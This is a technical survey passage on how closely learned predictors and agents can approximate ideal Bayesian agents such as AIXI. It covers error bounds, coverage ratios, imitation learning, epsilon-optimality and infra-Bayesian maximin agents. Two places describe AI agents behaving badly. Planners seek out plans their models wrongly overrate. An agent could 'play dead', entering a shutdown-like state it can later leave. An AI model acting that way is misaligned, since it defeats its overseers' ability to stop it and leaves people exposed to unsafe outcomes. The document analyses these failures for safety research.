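In probabilistic systems, small errors can accumulate over many steps. *Sound approximate and asymptotic probabilistic bisimulations for PCTL* (2021) therefore specifies an error per step and a number of steps. In its example, an ideal padlock and a real one count as similar over more steps only if the permitted error is larger. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (2017) relates the error per step to the total variation distance between whole runs. For example, if one alarm never goes off by mistake and another does with probability 0.001 at each step, their total variation distance over 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.63.

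*Retrenchment* describes the differences between two systems in words or logic instead of bounding them with a number. *Engineering and theoretical underpinnings of retrenchment* (Banach, Poppleton and colleagues, 2007) compares an unlimited store of numbers with a program that can hold ten. A "within" condition states which situations the comparison covers, and a "concedes" condition states how the program may deviate in them. In this example, the "concedes" condition says that adding an eleventh number produces the message FULL and puts the program into an overflow state.

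If the designer chooses a "within" condition that covers no situations, or a "concedes" condition that allows any deviation, a retrenchment relates any two systems and proves nothing. Even a useful retrenchment does not guarantee that the program has the ideal system's properties. The program resets after an overflow, which the ideal store never does, so the usual step-by-step proof cannot continue past that point. *Graded Refinement, Retrenchment, and Simulation* (2023) extends the method to systems that alternate between following an ideal closely and departing far from it, such as a controller that protects a building during an earthquake.

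Unlike a retrenchment, a bound on a learned predictor's average error usually does not specify where the program may deviate, so the whole error may fall on a few rare situations.

### Predictors close to a Bayesian mixture

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) works out what such a bound guarantees for a predictor trained on data from many environments. For each training sequence, the developer samples an environment according to its prior weight and uses it to generate the data. The resulting data is distributed according to the Bayesian mixture ξ, so ξ has the lowest expected log loss. A trained predictor ρ has an expected log loss η bits higher, where η is the KL divergence between ξ and ρ on this data.

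η is a total for the whole sequence, so even a small excess loss of 0.001 bits per symbol makes η equal to 1 over 1,000 symbols.

Li and Teng then ask how well ρ predicts in one particular environment μ with prior weight w. At each step they add up the squared differences between the true probabilities and the predicted ones. If the next symbol is certain and the predictor gives 50:50, the error is (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 1/2. They prove that the expected total error S over all time satisfies

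$$S(\mu,\rho)\;\le\;\frac{e\ln 2}{e-1}\left(\log_2\frac1w+\frac{\eta}{w}\right)$$

where the factor in front is about 1.1. For the ideal mixture, the bound is ln(1/w).

Suppose w = $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million, and η = 0.001. Then log₂(1/w) is 20 and η/w is about 1,049, so the bound is about 1,170, compared with about 14 for the ideal mixture. In a deterministic environment, the ideal mixture can predict 50:50 at most 27 times, while the bound for the approximate predictor allows more than 2,300 such predictions.

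The term η/w arises because the mixture gives every history at least w times the probability that μ gives it. An error on a history that μ always produces might therefore count only w times as much in training as it does in μ. The squared error between the mixture and μ is at most 13.9, and the squared error between ρ and the mixture, on data from μ, is at most ln 2 × 1,049, or about 727. The square roots of these errors behave like distances, so they can be added to bound the squared error between ρ and μ by (3.7 + 27.0)², or about 941. Li and Teng derive this slightly better bound from a more general theorem.

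### Errors after a rare prefix

No better analysis could remove the term η/w, because some predictors have errors this large. For example, an environment might print a fixed sequence whose first few symbols, its *prefix*, have probability $2^{-20}$ under the mixture. Li and Teng start with the mixture's predictions and change only those that follow this prefix.

1. After the prefix, replace the next 1,048 predictions along the sequence with 50:50.
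2. Each replacement costs at most one bit, and training data reach it with probability at most $2^{-20}$. The total cost is at most 1,048 × $2^{-20}$, which is just under 0.001 bits.
3. In the environment itself, the prefix always appears. All 1,048 replaced predictions are then wrong by 1/2, which gives a total error of at least 524.

The altered predictor is still within 0.001 bits of the mixture, so a developer who looked only at the average loss could hardly tell the two apart.

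For the construction to match the bound, the mixture must give the prefix a probability about equal to the environment's prior weight. Li and Teng show that a universal mixture contains infinitely many such cases. They consider strings of m ones, then a zero, then m arbitrary bits. There are $2^m$ of these strings but fewer than $2^m$ programs shorter than m bits, so at least one string has no program that short. An environment that prints this string and then zeros forever has a complexity K close to that of the string. A standard theorem about program lengths then implies that the mixture gives the string a probability of order $2^{-K}$, the same order as the environment's prior weight. The worst-case error in these environments is therefore of order $K+\eta\,2^K$.

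The exponential makes the guarantee very weak for environments that take many bits to describe. If K is 100, η has to be below about $10^{-30}$ bits to keep η/w below 1, and no realistic training process could measure a loss that precisely.

This worst-case result does not show that training produces predictors with errors in these places. A network might handle a rare environment well because that environment resembles common ones, but a small η does not establish that it will. The training loss also puts little pressure on the network to correct errors after a rare prefix.

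### Average error and the training mixture

Li and Teng prove that the excess error, averaged over environments according to their prior weights, is at most ln 2 × η, or about 0.0007 in the example. The rare-prefix construction is consistent with this bound, since an error of 524 in an environment with weight $2^{-20}$ adds only 0.0005 to the average.

The proof uses the fact that the mixture's prediction is an average of the environments' predictions, weighted by their current probabilities. For any set of numbers, the mean squared distance to a point equals the variance of the numbers plus the squared distance from the point to their mean. Moving the prediction away from the mixture's therefore increases its mean squared distance from the environments' predictions by exactly the square of the distance moved.

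This depends on the choice of distance. Li and Teng give a counterexample for the Hellinger distance, which Hutter and Muchnik used to measure convergence. One environment prints only ones and has weight 3/4, and the other prints only zeros and has weight 1/4. The mixture predicts a one as the first symbol with probability 3/4, and its average Hellinger error is about 0.45. Predicting a one with probability 9/10 lowers the error to about 0.42. The mixture is therefore not the best predictor for this distance, even on average. A small η also allows an excess error of order √η instead of η.

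Developers can improve the bound for situations they care about by training on them more often. If a family of environments makes up $2^{-20}$ of the training data, η/w for the family is about 1,049. Raising its share to 1% lowers that term to 0.1. The bound applies to the average over the family, not to each environment in it, and it assumes that training still achieves the same η on the new data. Changing the training data in this way also helps only with dangers that someone has thought to include.

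Li and Teng also consider two changes to the training target. In the first, developers label the training environments by category and keep the excess loss in each category below η bits. The average excess error in any category is then at most ln 2 × η, however rare the category. The predictor does not need the labels after training. The second is to minimise the expected square of the log loss, which penalises large losses more. This replaces η/w with its square root, so a term of 1,049 becomes 32. But η then measures a different quantity, the bound gains a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence's length, and the best predictor for this target is no longer the Bayesian mixture.

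A universal mixture also depends on the choice of machine, and a predictor trained on one machine's mixture may be tested on data from another's. If program lengths on the two machines differ by at most c bits, Li and Teng's bound on the average excess error is of order $c+4^c\eta$. Even for c = 10, which is very small for a translation between programming languages, $4^c$ is about a million.

All of these results assume that someone knows η, which is an expected loss over all possible data. A finite sample can be misleading. Suppose the data are fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, and a developer can choose between two predictors. The first predicts 0 with certainty, and the second assigns probability 1/4 to 1. If every flip in the sample is 0, training selects the first predictor, whose KL divergence from the truth is infinite. The probability of such a sample shrinks exponentially as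 the sample grows but is never zero, so the expected KL divergence is infinite for every sample size.

Squared error avoids this problem because it cannot exceed 2 per prediction. Li and Teng's theorems also hold, with different constants, if η bounds the squared distance from the mixture. Their guarantee for finite samples can still require a great deal of data because it depends on the probability of the rarest possible training sequence. For sequences of only 20 fair coin flips, it gives no assurance without trillions of samples.

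### Predictors that guide an agent

*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) extends Li and Teng's analysis to agents, whose actions determine which predictions they will need. One policy generates the training data, and the agent may follow another after deployment. The *coverage ratio* κ compares how often the two policies reach each history and action when both act in the mixture. It is the largest ratio of the deployed policy's frequency to the training policy's. If the training policy pressed a lever in 1% of episodes and the deployed policy always presses it, κ is 100.

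For an agent that runs for H cycles, Suwandi proves that the total squared error in an environment of prior weight w is at most

$$2\ln 2\left(\log_2\frac1w+\frac{\kappa\,\eta}{w}\right)$$

and never more than 2H. The penalty for a rare environment is now multiplied by the coverage ratio. With w = $2^{-20}$, η = 0.001 and κ = 100, a sharper form of the bound gives about 74,700, compared with 941 for a predictor that only observes.

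Coverage ratios can be very large even for simple behaviour. If the training policy presses one of two buttons at random, it presses the left button 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. A deployed policy that always presses left therefore has a κ of at least a million after 20 cycles, although its program is very short. If the deployed policy takes an action that training never included, the ratio is infinite, and a small η does not limit the prediction error after that action.

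The rarity of an environment and the rarity of an action do not always multiply. Suwandi shows that at any given history and action,

$$\frac{\text{frequency in }\mu\text{ after deployment}}{\text{frequency in training}}=\text{policy ratio}\times\frac{\text{current probability of }\mu}{\text{prior weight of }\mu}$$

The policy ratio compares how often the two policies reach that point in the mixture. The last fraction measures how strongly the history so far supports μ. If all environments look alike up to that point, this fraction is 1 and the environment's rarity has no effect. If the history has identified μ with certainty, the fraction is 1/w, and the product reaches its maximum, κ/w, wherever the policy ratio is also at its largest.

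Suppose one plant in 1,000 has a faulty boiler. A robot opened a valve in 1% of its training episodes, but it always opens the valve after deployment. In the next cycle, a warning light comes on if the boiler is faulty. The robot then has to predict a gauge reading that is equally likely to be high or low. An open valve and a lit warning light occur together in only one training episode in 100,000, but they occur every time the robot is deployed in a faulty plant, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 100,000. If the robot's predictor gives 75:25 for the gauge in this situation, the error adds only about 0.000002 bits to η. Without the warning light, the ratio would be 100, because the robot would have seen the same history in 1% of training episodes, whatever the state of the boiler.

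In this example, the robot opens the valve before the light comes on, so putting the rare action first does not prevent the two rarities from compounding. They compound at any later prediction that follows both the action and the evidence.

Suwandi also proves that a universal mixture makes the full product unavoidable for infinitely many computable environments. His construction uses Li and Teng's special strings. The training and deployed policies act identically until one of these strings appears. After that, the deployed policy always takes action r, while the training policy does so in only a share 1/κ of episodes. A predictor can then make κ times as many bad predictions for the same η. With a prefix of probability $2^{-20}$, a κ of 100 and η = 0.001, it can make 104,857 predictions of 50:50, which add about 52,400 to the total error. The agent has to run for more than 100,000 cycles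 to accumulate this much error.

Computable predictors can have errors of the same order. There are only finitely many histories up to a fixed horizon, so a table of fractions can store the bad predictor's probabilities as accurately as necessary. The error Suwandi guarantees for the table is a quarter of what he guarantees for the original construction. Each environment and horizon has its own table, and he gives no limit on the tables' size or running time. Allowing only small or fast predictors might therefore reduce the penalty, but he leaves this question open.

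More varied training environments do not remove the coverage problem, because the training data still contain few examples of what happens after actions that the training policy rarely takes. If training follows the deployed policy throughout 10% of its episodes, κ is at most 10, but developers cannot arrange this until they know the deployed policy.

Limited memory also sets a lower bound on η. Suppose a fair coin determines the first percept and the second percept repeats the first. A predictor that no longer stores the first percept loses one bit on average when predicting the second, however long it trains. If η = 1 and w = $2^{-20}$, then η/w is about a million.

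### No fixed budget for all horizons

Suwandi proves that no single computable predictor stays within a fixed KL budget of a universal mixture at every horizon, even if it only observes. The diagonal argument supplies a computable sequence in which the predictor gives each actual symbol a probability of at most 5/8. After H steps, the predictor has given the sequence a probability of at most $(5/8)^H$, while the mixture still gives it at least its prior weight w. Suwandi concludes that the KL divergence between them is at least

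$$wH\log_2(8/5)-1$$

This grows slowly but without limit as H increases. The logarithm is about 0.68. If w is $2^{-20}$, the expression is negative until H reaches $2^{20}/0.68$, so the bound has no effect for about the first 1.5 million steps.

Part of this delay arises because the formula uses 1 as an upper bound on an entropy term that is only about 0.00002 bits when the mixture gives the sequence a probability of $2^{-20}$. With the actual term, the proof shows that the predictor exceeds a budget of 0.001 bits after about 1,600 steps. A budget of 1 bit lasts for at most about 1.5 million steps.

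The weight w belongs to the sequence that defeats this predictor. A program for that sequence can contain the predictor's program, so a longer predictor may have a much smaller w. If w is $2^{-1000}$, the proof doesn't guarantee that the predictor exceeds a budget of 0.001 bits until about $10^{298}$ steps. The result therefore places no practical limit on a large neural network that runs for far fewer steps, though the network may exceed the budget much earlier for other reasons.

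Uncomputability limits what anyone can claim about a program. Li and Teng state their theorems for a predictor that stays within η bits of the mixture over an endless sequence, and no program meets that condition for a universal mixture. Their proof of the upper bound also works at each finite length, so a developer can still use the bound by choosing a horizon and bounding η up to that point. For any fixed horizon and any positive error margin, some finite table of predictions stays within the margin, as with AIXI's finite lifetimes, but the argument that such a table exists does not show how to find it.

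The theorems also cover only mixtures of environments that always produce a next symbol. Solomonoff's prior M includes programs that stall, and Suwandi notes that his proofs do not automatically extend to such priors. A developer can avoid stalling programs and the limit on the horizon by choosing a finite list of computable environments that never stall. A program can then calculate the mixture's probabilities to any accuracy, and it can keep the total error below a fixed limit forever by making the error smaller at each successive step.

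## From prediction error to actions and values

The theorems of Li and Teng and of Suwandi bound the errors in an agent's predictions, but safety depends on its actions. Developers who claim that code approximates an ideal agent could mean that it predicts like the ideal, that it earns nearly as much reward, or that it acts like the ideal. They usually measure prediction error during training and reward during testing, so it matters which of these claims imply the others.

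| If the code… | does it also… | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| acts like the ideal | earn nearly as much? | Yes, if the difference per cycle times the number of cycles is small |
| acts like the ideal | predict like it? | No, since a stored table of actions contains no predictions |
| predicts like the ideal in training | earn nearly as much? | Only if the training data covered the relevant actions |
| predicts like the ideal | act like it? | Not if two actions have nearly equal values |
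| earns nearly as much | act like the ideal? | Not unless every other policy earns clearly less |
| earns nearly as much | predict like the ideal? | Only roughly, and only if it succeeds at many long tasks |

### From similar actions to similar outcomes

Suppose that at every history, the code's action probabilities are within total variation distance ε of the ideal agent's. Then the probability of any event over T cycles in the same environment differs by at most Tε between the two agents. *PSG* (2026), a paper on ranking lists of items, proves this for worlds where an action determines the next state. The following argument also covers random environments.

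1. Run both policies side by side with shared random numbers. While their histories agree, their action probabilities overlap by at least 1 − ε, so we can draw the two actions in a way that makes them match with at least that probability.
2. After matching actions, the environment gives each percept the same probability in both runs, so we can give both runs the same percept.
3. The histories therefore first separate at any given cycle with probability at most ε, and they separate at some point in T cycles with probability at most Tε.
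4. An event can occur in one run and not in the other only if the histories have separated, so its two probabilities differ by at most Tε.

If ε is one in a million and T is 100,000, the bound is 0.1. Multiplying the chances that the code and the ideal choose the same action at each cycle gives a slightly tighter bound of 1 − (1 − ε)^T, or about 0.095. Some policies reach this bound. For example, if the ideal never opens an outer door and the code opens it with probability one in a million at each cycle, the code has a 9.5% chance of opening it at least once.

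The simulation lemma, a similar bound for errors in a model, can greatly overstate the resulting error in value. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a model error of 0.05 per step, its classical form allows a value error of about 250, even though the total return cannot exceed 100. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) explains that the classical proof lets the total misplaced probability exceed 1, and corrects this by tracking how much probability has been misplaced at each step.

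If the total return lies between 0 and 1, the same argument shows that expected returns differ by at most Tε, so an agent that acts enough like the ideal gets nearly as high an expected return. But a fall in return from 0.9 to 0.8 may be acceptable even when a rise in the probability of catastrophe from 0 to 0.1 is not. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) argue in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that a rise from one in a billion to 1% should concern us much more than a rise from 1% to 2%. For the bound to guarantee that the added probability stays below one in a billion over 100,000 cycles, ε must be below $10^{-14}$.

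If developers measure ε only in situations that the ideal policy creates, it doesn't limit the code's errors after its first mistake. Cohen and colleagues cite a result by Ross and Bagnell that the imitator's errors over T cycles can then reach T²ε. One factor of T comes from the chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the mistakes that can follow it. If ε is one in a million and a run lasts 1,000 cycles, the code can average one error per run.

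Limiting the ratio of the probabilities works better for events that must never happen. If the code never gives an action more than 1 + ε times the ideal's probability, no event becomes more than (1 + ε)^T times as likely as under the ideal. An event that is impossible under the ideal therefore stays impossible. With the numbers above, the factor is about 1.1.

Cohen and colleagues design an imitator that works on a similar principle. It keeps several leading models of the demonstrator, and its probability of taking an action is the lowest that any of these models assigns to that action. With the remaining probability, it lets the demonstrator choose. As long as the demonstrator's true policy is among the leading models, the imitator never takes an action that the demonstrator would never take. In 20 runs of a small simulation, the demonstrator had to choose in about 490 of 32,768 steps on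 average.

This approach doesn't help when the ideal always chooses a single action. The ideal gives every other action probability zero, so under the ratio limit the code must do the same. The code then has to match the ideal exactly, which no program can do for AIXI.

### From predictions to earnings

Suwandi considers an agent that picks the policy with the highest expected return according to a learned model ρ, when the ideal would use the Bayesian mixture ξ. The return for a whole run lies between 0 and 1. As before, η is the model's excess log loss in training. If the coverage ratio is at most κ for both the ideal policy π* and the chosen policy π̂, then

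$$0\;\le\;V_\xi^{\pi^*}-V_\xi^{\hat\pi}\;\le\;\sqrt{2\ln 2\;\kappa\,\eta}$$

where $V_\xi$ is the expected return in the mixture. With κ = 100 and η = 0.001, the guaranteed loss is only below about 0.37 on a scale of 1.

The proof first bounds the KL divergence under each policy by κη, or 0.1 bits. Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation distance between the real and predicted histories to about 0.19, so the model's estimate of each policy's return is off by at most 0.19. The estimate could be that much too low for the ideal policy and that much too high for the chosen one, for a total loss of up to 0.37. Any shortfall in the agent's search for the best policy adds to this loss. To guarantee a loss below 0.01 at the same coverage ratio, η would have to be about 1,400 times smaller.

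This bound says nothing when κ is infinite, so Suwandi also proves a version that charges for the chance of entering poorly covered situations. Choose a number c, and call a situation poorly covered if the deployed policy reaches it more than c times as often as the training policy did. Let $\delta_\pi(c)$ be the probability that policy π enters such a situation at least once in a run. Then

$$|V_\xi^{\pi}-V_\rho^{\pi}|\;\le\;\delta_\pi(c)+\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\,c\,\eta}$$

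Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of entering a corridor it never saw in training, and elsewhere its coverage ratio is at most 100. With η = 0.001, the model's estimate of the robot's return is off by at most 0.01 + 0.19 = 0.20. The 0.01 comes from the corridor and is counted once per run, however many cycles the robot spends there. If the same figures hold for the ideal policy, the loss from planning with the model is at most 0.39.

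The bound needs both terms. If a policy takes an untried action with probability q, and that action gives a reward of 1 in reality but 0 in the model, the model's estimate of the policy's return is off by exactly q even though η = 0. The square root is also necessary. Suppose a risky action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.49, the model predicts 0.51, and a safe action gives the same reward half the time. If the risky action was taken in 1% of training runs, η is about 0.00001, but the agent chooses that action and gets 0.01 less expected reward than it would from the safe one. The bound for this case is 0.04.

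These guarantees also assume that the agent chooses its policy at the start. An agent that chooses again at a later history needs a bound on the prediction errors from that point on. If training reaches the history with probability p, the excess loss after it can be as high as η/p. With η = 0.001 and p = 1/10,000, that is 10 bits, which is too large for the planning bound to guarantee anything.

### From earnings to predictions

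A high return on one task shows little about an agent's predictions, but success on many tasks shows more. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that pursue sequences of up to n subgoals in a finite, fully observed environment where every state remains reachable. They assume that for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The agent's choices then determine each transition probability P to within

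$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, a transition with probability 0.5 has an error of at most about 0.07. For a transition with probability 0.001, the error can be about 0.005, almost five times the probability. An agent can therefore perform well without having learnt how likely rare accidents are. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent pursues only immediate goals, an observer may learn nothing about the transition probabilities from its choices, even if they are perfect.

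### How accurate models lead to bad plans

An agent can lose a large part of its return even when its model is perfect on the training data. In one of Suwandi's counterexamples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. Another action gives the same reward with probability 0.9, but the model predicts 0.1. The training data include only the safe action, so η is zero. The agent therefore keeps taking the safe action, earns 0.4 less on average than it would with the other action, and never gets evidence of its mistake.

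Besides avoiding an action that its model underrates, as in that example, the agent can seek out the one plan that its model overrates. Suppose the agent presses one of two buttons 20 times. Every sequence gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, except twenty presses of the left button, which gives it with probability 0.25. The model is right about all the other sequences but predicts a probability of 0.75 for this one. Training with random presses almost never produces this sequence, so η is below one millionth of a bit. The deployed agent compares all the sequences and chooses this one every time, so its expected reward is 0.25 lower than with any other sequence.

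*SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, relates this to the *optimizer's curse*. Even if a model's estimates are right on average for every option, choosing the highest estimate favours options that the model overrates. Suppose 100 plans are each worth 0.5, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. The plan with the highest estimate will almost certainly appear to be worth 0.6.

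Experiments also show this effect. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) tested planners that repeatedly sample action sequences and keep those with the best predicted outcomes. On a task where an agent had to pass through a door between two rooms, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds of search and fell to 39% after 30, even though the predicted outcomes kept improving. In 7 of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, the share was at most 8%.

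On the door task, the model's predicted cost distinguished failing plans from successful ones about as well as random guessing. On a task where a robot arm moved a cube, limiting each action to the range seen in training did not reduce the share of failures, because the planner combined familiar actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. Tian and colleagues raised success on the door task from 39% to 76% by adding a second network that infers the actions from the predicted states, and penalising plans whose actions differ from the inferred ones. This check reduces the number of bad plans but does not bound the error of those that remain.

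### When a vanishing error changes the action

Good coverage does not guarantee that the code will act like the ideal agent. Another of Suwandi's examples has two equally likely environments. The left action gives a reward of 1 in the first and 0 in the second, and the right action does the reverse. Both actions have a value of 0.5 in the mixture, and the ideal agent breaks the tie by going left. The learned model gives the right action a value of 0.501, so the code goes right.

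Training tried both actions equally often, so the coverage ratio is only 2, and η is about 0.0000014 bits. The code also loses nothing on average over the two environments. But if the first environment is the real one, the ideal agent always gets 1 and the code always gets 0. If a reward of 0 means that a reactor overheats, the probability of overheating is 0 under the ideal agent and 1 under the code. This happens however small the model's error is, as long as it favours the right action.

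If the specification permits any top-scoring action, the code has not violated it. The ideal agent did well in the first environment because of its tie-breaking rule, so the specification never guaranteed that result. In a near-tie, however, the same model error can make the code violate the specification. If the first environment has probability 0.5001, only going left is optimal, but the code still goes right.

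### Why near-optimal behaviour can be unsafe

An epsilon-optimal agent has an expected value within epsilon of the best achievable. Leike and Hutter adopt this standard because we usually don't mind slightly suboptimal actions. That is reasonable for reward, but for safety the standard is much weaker than it sounds.

Suppose a robot in a chemical plant earns 0.900 if it waits for a pressure test. If it skips the test, it has a 99% chance of earning 0.905 and a 1% chance of causing an explosion and earning 0. The expected return from skipping is 0.99 × 0.905, or about 0.896. That is only about 0.004 less than waiting, so a standard of epsilon = 0.01 allows the robot to skip the test.

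If returns lie between 0 and 1, a disaster can lower the return by at most 1. A policy that causes a disaster with probability just under epsilon and otherwise acts optimally is therefore epsilon-optimal, however terrible the disaster is. Epsilon-optimality also allows unsafe actions with any probability if they don't affect reward. In *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) note that policies with the same reward may differ in rare states and in safety-critical behaviour.

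A designer could give disasters a large negative reward, but this helps only if the designer also makes the predictions more accurate or improves coverage. If an explosion subtracts 1,000 points, skipping the test loses about 10 points, which is more than Suwandi's original bound of 0.37 allows. But if returns now range from −1,000 to 1 and the prediction error stays the same, the bound grows to about 373, and a policy with a 37% chance of an explosion could still satisfy it.

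Another response is to require that every near-optimal policy be safe. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna take this approach to shutdown in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024). Suppose that in one environment, every policy within epsilon of optimal shuts down in fewer than N steps on average. They prove that in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within epsilon/2 of optimal shuts down in fewer than N + 1 steps, unless it "plays dead". An agent plays dead if it enters a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. Without that exception the theorem would be false, because an arbitrarily small change to the environment can create such a state.

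### Gaps between policies

The learned model cannot change the decision if the best policy is better than its rivals by more than the model's error. Suwandi proves this for a finite set of policies. Let Δ be the gap in expected return between the best policy and the best of those that are not optimal, and let κ be the largest coverage ratio of any policy in the set. If

$$\eta<\frac{\Delta^2}{2\ln 2\;\kappa}$$

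then the agent chooses an optimal policy. The reason is that any wrong choice would lose at least Δ, while the planning bound limits the loss to less than Δ. With Δ = 0.1 and κ = 100, η must be below about 0.00007 bits.

The set has to be finite because an agent that could randomise between the best policy and a worse one would have options with arbitrarily small gaps. The theorem doesn't determine which of several optimal policies the agent chooses, so it ensures safety only if all of them are safe.

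For policies that cover many situations, the gap can be tiny. If fires occur in one run in a million, a wrong decision during a fire lowers the expected return by at most one in a million. With κ = 100, the theorem rules out that mistake only if η is below about $10^{-14}$ bits. A safety argument can use a less demanding gap, where every unsafe policy falls short of the best one by more than the planning bound. The agent might then choose a slightly worse policy, but that policy would still be safe.

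Either kind of gap helps only if someone can establish its size, which is difficult when the ideal is uncomputable. In general, no program can determine when its estimates of AIXI's values are accurate enough to confirm a gap.

The problem can arise even when the gaps are large. On Leike and Hutter's machine, which presents halting questions, the better action's value is at least 1/8 higher whenever a question comes up. No procedure can confirm every gap of that size, because running it for both actions until it confirmed one would solve the halting problem.

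Optimisation theory has similar results. *Iterative Optimization of Multidimensional Functions on Turing Machines under Performance Guarantees* (2025) reports that the lowest point of a computable continuous function is computable if it is unique, but if there are several, there may be no program that computes any of them. *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves that for a large class of problems, no program can find the best solution even to within a constant error. For some of these problems, a program can still compute the best achievable value.

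A developer can avoid this obstacle by replacing the universal mixture with a finite list of computable environments and fixing the number of cycles. Suwandi notes that if all the probabilities and returns are fractions, a program can calculate every policy's value and the gaps exactly by working backwards from the last cycle. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of cycles, since two actions and two percepts give about $10^{12}$ histories of 20 cycles. Also, a gap of 0.1 in this finite setting would not show that AIXI has one.

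## Infra-Bayesian agents and guarantees used as specifications

A developer who compares code with an ideal agent has to bound the distance between them in predictions, value or actions. If the developer only wants what a theorem guarantees, the guarantee can be the specification, and the code need not resemble any ideal agent.

The guarantee might be a bound on *regret*, the reward an agent loses compared with a stated benchmark. The specification is then a set of policies:

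$$\{\pi : \mathrm{Regret}_T(\pi,\mu)\le B(T)\ \text{ for every environment }\mu\text{ in the class}\}$$

Here T is the number of rounds and B(T) is the largest regret allowed. Any program whose policy is in this set refines the specification, whether it uses a Bayesian mixture, a neural network or a stored table. An avoidance guarantee, such as Ebtekar and Cohen's, can also serve as a specification.

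Someone still has to prove that the code meets the guarantee. If an uncomputable agent meets it, then the guarantee can be met, but possibly not by a program, as with the specification for HALTS.

Researchers who study infra-Bayesian agents mostly choose a class of environments, state a bound and look for an algorithm that achieves it. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, calls this "a sort of frequentist approach".

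### Hypotheses that leave something open

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. Bayesian guarantees usually require the true environment to be among the agent's hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy consider this requirement unrealistic for agents in the physical world, because the world is far more complex than the agent (*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, 2025).

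For each action, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions over outcomes instead of a single distribution. This is a *credal set*, which is closed and convex, so it includes every weighted average of its members. The environment may follow any distribution in the set and may switch between them from round to round. The *lower expectation* of a reward function f over a credal set Ψ is the worst case:

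$$\underline{\mathbb E}_\Psi[f]=\min_{\mu\in\Psi}\mathbb E_\mu[f]$$

The agent chooses the action with the highest lower expectation, a rule known as *maximin*.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent and tested it on a choice between two arms of a slot machine. Arm 1 pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change in every round, for reasons unknown to the agent. The arms' lower expectations are 0.3 and 0.4, so the agent pulls arm 2.

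A Bayesian agent would need a prior over the possible probabilities. With a uniform prior, it would also choose arm 2. But if its prior were concentrated on 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, it would choose arm 1 and might average only 0.3.

If the specification is "earn at least 0.4 per round on average, in expectation, whatever the probabilities are", a program that always pulls arm 2 refines it without calculating any lower expectations. A program that pulls arm 1 in 1% of rounds does not, because it guarantees only 0.399. The infra-Bayesian agent keeps to this guarantee even when it could earn more. If arm 1 pays with probability 0.7 in every round and arm 2 with probability 0.4, the agent still pulls arm 2, however often it learns that arm 1 would have paid, because its only hypothesis allows arm 1's probability to fall to 0.3 in the next round.

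Kosoy (2024) points out in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* that choosing at random can improve the worst case. Suppose an urn contains between 30% and 70% red balls and the rest are black. A bet that pays 1 for the right colour has a lower expectation (the worst-case expected payoff) of 0.3 on either colour. An agent that flips a fair coin to choose the colour has an expected payoff of 0.5, whatever the urn contains.

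Kosoy uses an example about traffic lights to show how a simple hypothesis can be true of a complicated environment. Residents of a neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema, depending on the weather, the films and the traffic lights. The hypothesis specifies the expected total number of these trips and the expected number of trips on a third road. It does not specify how the residents divide their trips between the beach and the cinema. The hypothesis can therefore be described with two numbers. It can be true even if no program the city could run would predict the residents' choices.

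Suppose every second symbol of a sequence is 0 and the others come from the diagonal construction that defeats a particular predictor. That predictor cannot learn the whole sequence, but the partial hypothesis "every second symbol is 0" is short and true, and it is all an agent needs if it bets only on those symbols.

### Updating without changing the plan

If an agent updates each distribution in a credal set by Bayes' rule and then takes the worst case, it may abandon a plan that was best at the start. For example, suppose a robot will see a green or a red light with equal probability. After a green light it can go left or right, and after a red light it has no choice. It considers two models:

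| | Reward after red | Left after green | Right after green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |

Before the light appears, planning to go left is worth 0.5 under either model. Planning to go right is worth 0.2 under model 1 and 0.7 under model 2, so its worst case is 0.2. The robot therefore plans to go left. Once the light is green, going left has a worst case of 0 and going right has a worst case of 0.4, so a robot that considers only what happens after the green light switches to going right.

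The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by keeping the value of the outcomes that did not occur. Each distribution μ has a weight λ and an offset b. After an observation L, the update is

$$(\lambda\mu,\;b)\;\mapsto\;(\lambda\mu L,\;b+\lambda\,\mu((1-L)g))$$

where μL is the part of μ in which L occurs, and the last term is the expected return g from the part in which it doesn't. Aryal and colleagues then rescale the results. In the example, model 2 has an offset of 0.5 from the red branch and model 1 has an offset of 0. After green, left is therefore worth 0.5 under both models, while right is worth 0.2 under model 1, and the robot keeps to its plan.

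### The likeness to nondeterministic programs

Computer scientists use the same mathematics for programs that leave choices open. *Correctness by construction for probabilistic programs* (McIver and Morgan, 2020) describes a language with probabilistic choices, which have stated probabilities, and *demonic* choices, which are left open and assumed to turn out as badly as possible. Such a program maps each initial state to a set of distributions over final states. *Quantifier Elimination and Craig Interpolation, Quantitatively* (2025) defines the program's worth as a lower expectation, which is the lowest expected value among the distributions it can produce.

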